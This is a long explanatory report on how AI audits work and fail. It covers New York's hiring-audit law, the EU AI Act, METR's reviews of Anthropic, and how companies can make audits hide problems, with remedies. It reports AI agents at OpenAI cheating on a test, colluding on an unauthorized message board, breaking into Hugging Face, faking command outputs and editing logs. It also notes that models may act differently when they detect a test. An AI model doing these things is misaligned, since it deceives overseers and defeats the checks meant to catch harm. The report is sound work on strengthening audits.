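Real records can also mislead. The law allows an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same product, so an employer can post an audit with little or no data from its own hiring. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other large employers seem to have posted some results from the same analyses of one vendor's software. Pooling gives the auditor a bigger sample, but employers set their own cut-off scores, and software that treats groups equally at one cut-off may not do so at another.

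The most common problem, found in 83% of the audits, was that the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. A few audits had more unknown applicants than known ones. The auditor must state how many are unknown but leaves them out of the ratios.

Suppose the software advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and their ratio would fall to 0.6. If all 50 advanced instead, the women's rate would be 63%, and the men's ratio would fall below 0.8.

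Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave enough detail. In the worst case, which they acknowledge is an extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could really be below 0.8. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure was 28%. Even 28% is enough to make a clean result doubtful. Requiring auditors to publish the possible range next to the ratio would have warned readers.

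Auditors often disagreed about the arithmetic too. The law defines an impact ratio as a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, so no ratio can exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained one that did. Some auditors had apparently left out small groups when finding the highest rate. One auditor awarded "passes" even when the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm failed anyone.

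The auditors knew about many of these weaknesses. In a 2024 interview study by Groves and colleagues, as summarised by Gerchick and colleagues, some auditors described trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the loose rules would let a dishonest firm pick whichever data looked best. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list the reliability of the data among the law's main problems. They work for an audit firm that built software for these audits, so they may have had a reason to praise the law.

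### Few audits and little enforcement

Only nineteen audits appeared in the law's first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). Wright and colleagues (2024) had students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports on 18 of them, under 5%, and notices to candidates on 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the software alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. An employer that says its recruiters make up their own minds can conclude that it needs no audit, and an outsider can't tell whether they do. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit may mean that the employer has no such software, has decided that the law doesn't cover its use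 of the software, or is ignoring the law.

Even the published audits were hard to find, because the city keeps no public collection and employers choose where to post their reports. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching. Some employers and auditors posted the new audit at the same web address as the previous year's, which removed the old results. The team had 25 audit reports from 2023 and found a 2024 successor for only 13 of them, although the law requires a new audit every year that the software remains in use.

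The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing for employers by the law firm DLA Piper, gives the main results. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. These were not proven violations, but even if half were false alarms, the department would have missed most of the rest.

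The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It also relied on complaints from the public, and when the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to make test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Complaints are also a weak way to find bad audits because candidates rarely know why software rejected their applications.

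The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to send complaints to the right place, train its staff, write down its procedures and, in some cases, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate the software. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so real enforcement would give employers a reason to publish. It would also catch audits that leave out required details, such as the date the employer began using the software, which Gerchick and colleagues could not find in 86% of cases. But the department can't punish an auditor for a misleading median or an uninformative pool of data, because the rules allow both.

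Since January 2026, Illinois's amended Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in hiring and has banned its discriminatory use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The ban supplies the criterion New York left out. An employer whose software discriminates has broken the law even if its paperwork is in order, though someone still has to find the discrimination.

### Licences for private verifiers

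Several American lawmakers want the government to decide who may audit AI. The best-known proposal is SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025 with Fathom's backing. It would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and withdraw the designation from those that did poor work. Certification would have been voluntary, but the original bill gave developers who had it a defence against lawsuits over harm their AI had caused. The bill did not pass that year. Supporters now usually call these certifying bodies independent verification organisations.

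A licence would have dealt with one of New York's failures, because an auditor who used random numbers could have lost the right to work. It would have done less to ensure that audits used good criteria. Under SB 813, each organisation applying for a licence would have submitted its own plan for judging and reducing risk, so a developer could have looked for the one with the easiest plan. Developers in California would also have had a stronger reason to seek an easy certificate than employers in New York, who gain little from a favourable audit beyond permission to use their software, because the legal defence might have protected a certified developer from a large damages claim. The attorney general would have needed to inspect the verifiers' work closely, and New York's experience suggests that an agency without the right expertise may not manage that.

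California's much milder 2025 law on frontier AI makes large developers disclose how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to hire any. The Illinois law that Bramwell criticised does require an audit of AI developers, so Illinois may become the first state to find out whether enough competent auditors exist.

### The European Union

For decades, the European Union has licensed private inspectors for products such as lifts and medical devices, and its AI Act extends this system to AI. Before selling a "high-risk" AI system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For some systems, the check is done by a notified body, a testing organisation that a national authority has designated as competent and independent. A notified body may not sell consulting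 that would compromise its independence, and the authority can withdraw its designation.

The Act therefore specifies who may audit, but it requires these auditors less often than its reputation suggests. Developers of hiring software, which the Act classes as high-risk, may do their own conformity assessment, so New York's law demands more independence for this software than the Act does. The Act requires a notified body mainly for products that already needed one, such as many medical devices, and for some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features.

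Europe's criteria are also unfinished. The EU AI Act's requirements are broad, for instance that training data be "sufficiently representative". European standards bodies are turning them into detailed technical rules called harmonised standards, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date.

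The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI inside regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, largely because the standards were not ready. The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

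No notified body checks general-purpose models. Their developers can instead follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to bring in independent external evaluators for models that could cause harm on a very large scale. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. Because so few evaluators are available, the second exception could apply often.

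The Code also commits signatories to assurance, meaning evidence that the company's whole system for managing risk works. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that a signatory must make someone responsible for assurance and report the results to its board. The Code puts no direct duties on an outside assurance provider, and the company may give the job to its own internal auditors, who would have the access that outsiders often lack but would still be employees of the company they audit.

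In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues reported little evidence that anyone was checking AI companies' governance as a whole. Outside assessors mostly tested particular models for particular dangers, and rarely looked at what companies did with powerful models before release. METR's work at Anthropic has since gone further.

### METR at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, assesses frontier models. Such work usually happens under private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published, as Brundage and colleagues point out. METR does publish its main terms, which changed considerably during the autumn of 2026. METR (2026) described a test of a new model in September, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) described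 a light review in October. The largest assessment followed in November.

| Published | Subject | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | The research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one staff interview and ten working days of access to the model | To review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
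| 20 October | The company's case that misaligned models posed little danger | Only the internal version of its August risk report | To veto publication or remove any part; it removed nothing |
| 5 November | How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research | Extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | To remove non-public information; METR could say whether that affected its findings |

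METR had already shown it was willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to provide much evidence about the overall risk. Some of the other evidence was confidential, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the reviewers did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

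METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the November assessment, and they were at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, headcount and how staff used AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance. METR had the interviews and computing records expected in a moderate-assurance audit, but it depended on Anthropic's own measurements of its newest models.

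Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists as a condition that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess. These measures remove the most obvious conflicts of interest. But METR can't do this work without access, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, so an evaluator in METR's position still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

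METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times, and not everyone on its team agreed with the main conclusion. One index of test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

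### Where METR disagreed with the company

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher but considered it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

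The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3, and nobody outside the company could have known the actual figure without seeing the private report. An outside assessor with good access can catch this sort of problem, which a test of the finished model can't reveal.

The disagreement mattered for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold meant to give early warning that AI is speeding up research to a dangerous degree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not giving its official position, went further and said the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic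 acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

Part of the trouble is that a speed-up can be defined in several ways. As Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports it, Anthropic's claim compared the pace of its research with what the pace would be without AI. METR's main estimate compared current progress with progress in an earlier period, and METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 0.8 of that rise, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI would have made research about 1.7 times as fast. METR and Anthropic could therefore both be right. An agreed criterion would have specified which comparison counts and how to treat an estimate very close to the limit.

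Anthropic also sets its own threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. There may be good reasons for the update, since the technology is changing quickly. But when a company can revise its criteria between assessments, it is harder for outsiders to tell whether the risk has changed or only the criteria have.

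### What readers could not check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, which is much better than if the report had left evidence out without saying so.

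Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, because a description of what speeds up research at one laboratory would help its competitors, and faster progress everywhere might be dangerous. But a company that wanted to hide embarrassing results could give the same reason, and readers can't tell which motive is the real one. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

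The removed evidence might have made METR's case look stronger or weaker. Mowshowitz reads the report as a hint that METR has a better argument than the one it could publish. But METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own staff nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to put it all together. Another evaluator might have reached a figure of 1.4 from the same files.

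No one is currently responsible for checking METR's work. In American accounting, an inspector can demand an auditor's files and must keep them confidential, so a company's trade secrets do not prevent a check on its auditor. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see METR's full report. It would be quicker for Anthropic to allow re-performance, in which a suitably qualified team goes through the same evidence without first seeing METR's answer. Anthropic is already working with two other evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

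## How can an audit be made to hide a problem?

A company can get a false clearance by picking a lenient auditor, keeping the problem outside the audit's scope, controlling the evidence, presenting a system that differs from the one its customers use, or softening or withholding the report. The auditor may do honest work in most of these cases. For example, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years, and the testers measured correctly. Researchers have shown that if the company controls the only way to query its system, an auditor can't tell false answers from true ones by studying the answers.

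### Choosing a lenient auditor

Brazil requires mine owners to have engineers regularly certify that their dams are stable. In 2018, according to Brazilian prosecutors, the engineering firm Tractebel refused to certify the mining company Vale's dam near Brumadinho. Vale replaced Tractebel with the German inspection company TÜV SÜD, which certified it. The dam collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility.

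Someone who read only the certificate could not have known that another firm had refused to give one. American securities rules address this problem with a simple disclosure requirement. A listed company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements, and the departing auditor writes a letter saying whether the company's explanation is accurate.

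AI companies have no such duty. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, which worries some experts. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Anthropic gave METR a great deal of access that autumn, and METR criticised it, so the refusal does not show that Anthropic wanted an easier examiner. But a company that did want one could refuse in the same way.

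### Narrowing the scope

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had inspected at least two of the factories inside for a European retailers' scheme. The scheme covered matters such as wages, working hours and fire safety, but did not ask auditors to check whether the building was structurally sound. A buyer can draw the wrong conclusion from a satisfactory report even if nobody left out a check on purpose.

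A recent AI investigation had a narrow scope by agreement. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on a hacking test. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

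The agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Nearly all the data came from one week, although OpenAI had said elsewhere that agents had been using such message boards since May and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after that week. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions, and could not question the main model involved.

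The three investigators took no payment, and one of them, Greenblatt, openly lists the exclusions, so a careful reader will not overrate their report. OpenAI's own report, which drew partly on their work, poses a larger risk. The investigators did not see it before publication or check its claims, but a hurried reader might assume they did. A standard could require the auditor to publish the questions it asked to examine but the company ruled out.

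### Controlling the evidence

Wirecard, a German payments company, was worth more than Deutsche Bank in 2018. It said it worked through partner companies in countries where it had no licence, and commissions from these partners supposedly produced most of its profit. A trustee supposedly held the money for Wirecard in trust accounts in Singapore and later in the Philippines. An auditor who wanted to check the profits therefore had to check the balances of those accounts.

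EY audited Wirecard for about a decade and approved its accounts every year up to 2018. According to the *Financial Times*, for three of those years EY did not ask the Singapore bank directly whether it held the money. EY relied instead on documents from the trustee and Wirecard.

PYMNTS's *Ex-Wirecard CEO Ordered to Pay $155 Million Over Unpaid Loans* recounts that Wirecard's troubles began in early 2019 with a newspaper report that the company had forged documents connected to its Asian business. Germany's financial regulator responded by banning investors from betting against Wirecard's shares for two months and filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. Wirecard later hired KPMG for a special audit, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not confirm that the profits of Wirecard's partners or about €1 billion of the cash existed.

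EY then asked the two Philippine banks directly. They replied that the documents were forgeries and that Wirecard was not a customer. Wirecard went bankrupt in June 2020 after it emerged that €1.9 billion supposedly held in the Philippines did not exist. Baker McKenzie (2025) calls the case "one of the biggest financial scandals in post-war German history". In 2023 Germany's audit oversight body fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking new listed clients for two years.

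Courts in Singapore have jailed several people over the affair. European Business Magazine's *Wirecard Executives Handed Record Prison Sentences* says that one of them, a former finance manager, received 21 months. The German criminal trial of Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, began in December 2022. It still had no verdict in April 2026, when Braun had spent more than five years in custody, according to the Financial Times' *Wirecard trial shows the risks of slow legal process* (2026). Braun denies the charges and blames a shadow network inside the company. Vindobona's *Wirecard Scandal* (2025) reports that the other main suspect, Jan Marsalek, is still at large, presumably in Russia.

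EY could have asked the bank years earlier at almost no cost. Under the auditing rules, auditors were already supposed to prefer evidence straight from an outside party over copies from the client, so the failure was more in EY's work than in the rules.

An AI auditor can check a developer's spreadsheet of training runs against the cloud provider's own record of how many chips the developer used. The auditor, not the developer, should also choose which days' logs to read. If the developer owns its data centres, there is no outside supplier to ask, so the auditor would need to read the meters and machines directly.

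Records can be wrong even when the company is honest. In the Hugging Face case, more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators received contained false outputs, because the agents found a way to appear to run one command while running another. These were all crude trials that the investigators easily noticed. Some agents also edited logs, though the investigators did not see them alter the original records behind the transcripts. An auditor should therefore get transcripts from a system that the agents cannot write to.

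A company can also train many models and submit only the one that scores best. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) classes this as "soft" manipulation, as distinct from "hard" manipulation such as editing a model's parameters by hand. If each version of an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a known test by luck, and the results are independent, a developer that tries 30 versions has about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95^30) of finding one that passes.

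An auditor who sees the training data and code can catch the hand editing. The selection is harder to detect, because everything the company discloses about the chosen model may be true. The paper's remedy is pre-registration. The developer files its plan for training and choosing models in advance, and the auditor uses the code and data to confirm that the submitted model came from that plan. Fresh test questions would also help, since a model that did well on the old ones by luck will probably do worse on new ones.

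### Presenting a different system

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that cheated on emissions tests, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. The wheels turned but the steering wheel hardly moved. Volkswagen's software monitored the steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and turned the pollution controls fully on when the combination matched a test. On the road it turned them down, which reduced wear on parts of the exhaust system, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs.

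In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions while working for an environmental group that wanted to show how clean American diesels were. They put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens that had passed in the California regulator's laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit.

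When regulators asked for an explanation, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled the cars for a software update that was supposed to solve the problem. The California regulator tested the updated cars, changed its usual procedure and found that emissions were still too high. California and federal regulators then refused to approve the next year's models until Volkswagen explained the results. The company admitted cheating in September 2015, and eventually acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software used to cheat.

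According to the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy, importing cars under false statements, and obstruction of justice. The obstruction charge arose because staff had destroyed documents. The company paid $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties.

The road tests caught Volkswagen because the cars' software did not detect that they were tests. More laboratory tests would not have helped, because each would have triggered the same software. AI models may also behave differently when something about a question suggests a test, even if nobody at the company intended it.

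Online companies can adapt to their examiners even more easily, because they can see who is asking. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters uncovered in 2025. Meta runs a public library of the advertisements on its platforms, and Japanese regulators searched it for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements that came up. The deletions helped some users, but the regulators' searches no longer showed how common scams were in the rest of the library, and Meta avoided the cost of checking advertisers systematically.

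### Why more questions do not help

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, show that an auditor in a similar position can't detect the deception at all. (Fairwashing means making an unfair system look fair.) Their argument depends on four assumptions:

- The auditor can question the system only through an interface that the company runs, and sees only the answers.
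- The company can recognise the auditor's questions, and knows what the auditor will calculate and which result counts as a pass.
- The company can return any answers it likes, and some set of answers would pass.
- The auditor does not know the correct answers or the answers that customers receive.

Suppose a lender approves 60 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.5, far below the four-fifths threshold. An auditor submits 100 applications from men and 100 from women, and the lender changes 20 of the women's refusals to approvals. The auditor counts 60 approvals for men and 50 for women, a ratio of 0.83, and clears the lender.

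A fair lender that really approved 50 of those women could have sent the same answers, so no calculation that uses only the answers can tell the two lenders apart. If the auditor sends 20,000 applications, the dishonest lender changes its answers to 2,000 of them.

The impossibility argument covers any criterion that the company could satisfy by changing its answers, including a limit on how often a chatbot helps with dangerous requests. It does not show how often companies cheat. The paper also includes a formula for how many answers a company must change to fool the auditor, but the printed version gives a negative number because it subtracts at least 1 from the 0.8 threshold. The impossibility argument does not depend on that formula.

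The first assumption fails if the auditor can see more than the answers. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers, models that answer yes or no, and simulated a developer that answered some questions with the model's response to a different input. They trained a detector to spot the false responses and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The detector scored about 0.5 when it saw only the model's yes-or-no answers, however much data or computing power it had. When it also had the model's raw scores and all its internal calculations, it averaged roughly 0.7, which still means many mistakes. These models had only five inputs each, so the figures may not carry over to a large language model.

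### A second source of answers

The fourth assumption is easier to remove. The auditor in the lending example could pick 10 of the 100 women at random and resubmit their applications through the lender's ordinary website, as any customer would. The lender changed 20 of the 100 answers, so there is about a 90% chance that the 10 include at least one woman whose answer was changed. With 20 applications, the chance is above 99%. The auditor would then see the same woman approved in the audit and refused on the website.

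Honest companies sometimes give different answers too, for example because the website asks about income in a different way. Suppose that happens 6% of the time. In a sample of 50 women, an honest lender would produce about 3 mismatches and the dishonest one about 12. If the auditor accuses any lender with 7 or more mismatches, it wrongly accuses an honest lender about 3% of the time and catches the dishonest one about 97% of the time.

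Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this kind of comparison in a simulation using census data on incomes. Their model strongly favoured men, and a simulated company changed just enough answers about women to pass the audit. The two sources did not record the same information, so the auditor had to guess each person's sex from their first name, which worked for 94.2% of the French names in the test. The auditor could ask 750 questions. It caught the company 70% of the time when it used 127 of them for comparisons, and practically every time when it used about 340.

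The company must not supply the figure for normal mismatches. If the lender persuaded the auditor that 24% was normal, 12 mismatches out of 50 would look ordinary. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that can influence this figure can always hide its changes. They compare the rule against such influence to auditor independence in accounting.

A chatbot may give different answers to the same question, so the auditor has to compare how often each version gives dangerous answers. Suppose the audit interface gives none in response to 500 requests, while ordinary customer accounts get 10 from the same requests, or 2%. If the audit interface had the same 2% rate, the chance of getting none would be about 1 in 24,000 (0.98^500). Before concluding that the company manipulated the audit, the auditor would have to rule out innocent explanations, such as a safety filter the company had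 added to one version that morning.

The method works only if the company can't recognise the auditor's customer accounts. It also can't be used on systems without customers, such as an AI company's internal research models or versions with their safeguards turned off, because there is no public website to compare them with.

A second source also can't help if the company changes its system for everyone in a way that improves only the score. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) examines platforms that replace some harmful posts with variants that do just as much harm but score better on the auditor's measure. The paper proposes publishing groups of posts that count as equally harmful and scoring them together. So far the evidence comes from artificial data, and someone would have to keep the groups up to date.

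### What the auditor knows in advance

Sometimes the auditor has no second source but knows many of the correct answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) gives the auditor a private set of labelled examples, such as posts that a moderation system should clearly allow. The auditor asks the company's system about these examples, then checks whether the answers treat the groups equally and whether they contain more errors than a competent system from an honest company would make.

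To look fair, a dishonest company has to change some correct answers into wrong ones, which raises its number of errors. The auditor must keep the test examples secret, because a company that knows them and how many errors the auditor will tolerate can always choose answers that pass the checks for both fairness and errors. A public test set therefore gives no protection against this kind of deception.

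The method also fails if the correct answers already treat the groups equally, because the company's changes then bring its answers closer to the correct ones. And it assumes that an honest company's system never exceeds the error limit. An honest company with a mediocre system would fail the second check, and the auditor would wrongly accuse it of lying.

The researchers tested the method on American census records, where models predicted whether people had jobs, and on photographs of celebrities, where models predicted features such as whether the person was smiling. They simulated dishonest companies by taking four standard techniques for making a model fairer and applying them only to the answers the auditor saw. They measured how large a gap between groups a company could hide without exceeding the error limit.

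The companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, often the model's entire unfairness. The researchers increased the number of examples from 100 to 5,000, but this stopped the concealment in only one of the four cases shown, smile detection. Smiles are easy to recognise, so good models make few errors and the auditor could set a tight limit. In the other three cases, models varied more even without manipulation, and dishonest companies could hide unfairness within that variation.

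Frontier AI probably resembles those three cases. Nobody knows in advance how well a new model should do at finding software flaws, so an auditor can't easily call a low score suspicious. Knowing how older models did may help a little. If last year's model solved 30 of the auditor's private problems and the new one solves 12, the auditor should ask why.

### Hiding the sample

In an ordinary audit, the company knows which questions count. If there are 400 questions, split evenly between two groups, it can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing only two answers. Godinot and colleagues propose an audit that keeps the company from knowing which questions count. The company first answers a much larger set of questions and locks the answers so that it can't alter them later. The auditor then retrieves a random sample using a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval,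 which prevents the company from learning which answers the auditor took and the auditor from reading the rest.

The company now has to make the whole set look fair, which means changing more answers. The auditor also includes a few control questions to which it already knows the system's real answers, for example from a customer account. Suppose a company wants to hide a gap of 10 percentage points, and the auditor has five control questions, each with an 80% chance of escaping the company's notice. According to the paper's formulas, requiring the company to answer 2,000 questions raises the auditor's chance of catching it from about 18% in the ordinary audit to about 48%.

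The 48% is probably too high, because the formula assumes the company changes enough answers to pass 95% of the time, and a careful company might need to change fewer. In calculations on real data sets, Godinot and colleagues found that hiding the sample often roughly doubled the chance of detection. But where one group made up only 8% of a set of online posts, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 control questions.

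### Proving which model answered

Cryptography could offer a more direct check. Before the audit, the company would publish a digital fingerprint of its model, which reveals nothing about the model. Each answer would then come with a proof that this exact model had produced it. If customers' answers also came with proofs that matched the fingerprint, the company could not give the auditor a different model without someone noticing. Proofs for the auditor's answers alone would not show which model customers get.

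*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can prove a language model's complete calculation. Speed is the main obstacle. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* cites 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a small model on a single processor core. At that rate, proving a 500-token answer would take almost 21 hours. The start-up Attestable announced a faster system in August 2026, but it handles only shorter texts, requires simplified arithmetic and has early results on just one chip.

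Methods that need less computation than a full proof prove less or require more trust. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, which a checker can use to detect a changed model. The checker has to run the same model, so an auditor would need the weights or a secure place to use them. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, also look for alternatives to full proofs, mainly to protect customers from a hosting company that charges for an expensive model and runs a cheap one. Secure chips can also certify what they are running, but the auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

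These methods would let an auditor's finding about one model count as a finding about the model in use, but none of them shows that a model is safe.

### Softening or withholding the report

Arconic made the cladding panels on Grenfell Tower in London, where a fire killed 72 people in 2017. In 2004 the company had the panels fire-tested in two forms, riveted flat and folded into shallow boxes. The folded form did far worse. Arconic did not give that result to the British body that certified the panels, and builders used the folded form on the tower. A public inquiry concluded in 2024 that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger, which the company denies.

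The laboratory had found the problem, so a better test would not have helped. In medicine, researchers must register most clinical trials before they start, so that others can notice when results never appear. AI audits could have a similar public register. A company could still keep sensitive findings confidential, but it couldn't commission three audits and mention only the most favourable.

A company can also influence the wording of an audit report before publication. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. The negotiators discussed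 having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

The second restriction protects secrets, but it also keeps evaluators from comparing companies and makes each evaluator more dependent on a single client. Staff could speak less freely in interviews if they are being watched. Another person who knew of past dealings with the companies pointed out that evidence on a model's risk can also contain valuable secrets, so neither side can settle the matter by separating the two.

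In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from the removals METR points out (reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). A statement like this is useful if readers trust the auditor.

### What the remedies cost

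Most of the simpler remedies are available now, and the main obstacle is that no one can make AI companies accept them.

| Concealment | Remedy | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient auditor | Public notice of every change of auditor, with a letter from the old one | A little paperwork | In use for American listed companies |
| Narrow scope | A published list of questions that the company ruled out | Almost nothing, apart from embarrassment | Ready |
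| Controlled evidence | Samples that the auditor chooses; records straight from banks or cloud providers | Staff time, and the company's permission for suppliers to talk | Routine in accounting; AI has no agreed procedure |
| Different system | Repeat questions through ordinary customer accounts | Usage fees and the effort of staying unrecognised | Ready for public products, impossible for internal models |
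| Different system | Private test questions | Experts must write new ones whenever the old ones leak | Ready, but weak where nobody knows what score to expect |
| Different system | A hidden sample | The company answers several times as many questions | Working code, but only small trials |
| Different system | Cryptographic proofs | A great deal of computing for each answer | Not ready for frontier models |
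| Withheld report | A public register of audits; publication rights agreed before work starts | Little money, but some loss of secrecy | Medicine has registers; AI has none |

Protected whistleblowers can help against all of these methods. Pav Gill, a Wirecard lawyer in Singapore, learned of suspected forgery in 2018, saw head office suppress an internal investigation and later passed documents to the *Financial Times*. In August 2015, a Volkswagen employee defied instructions from superiors and told the California regulator about the cheating, about two weeks before the company formally admitted it.

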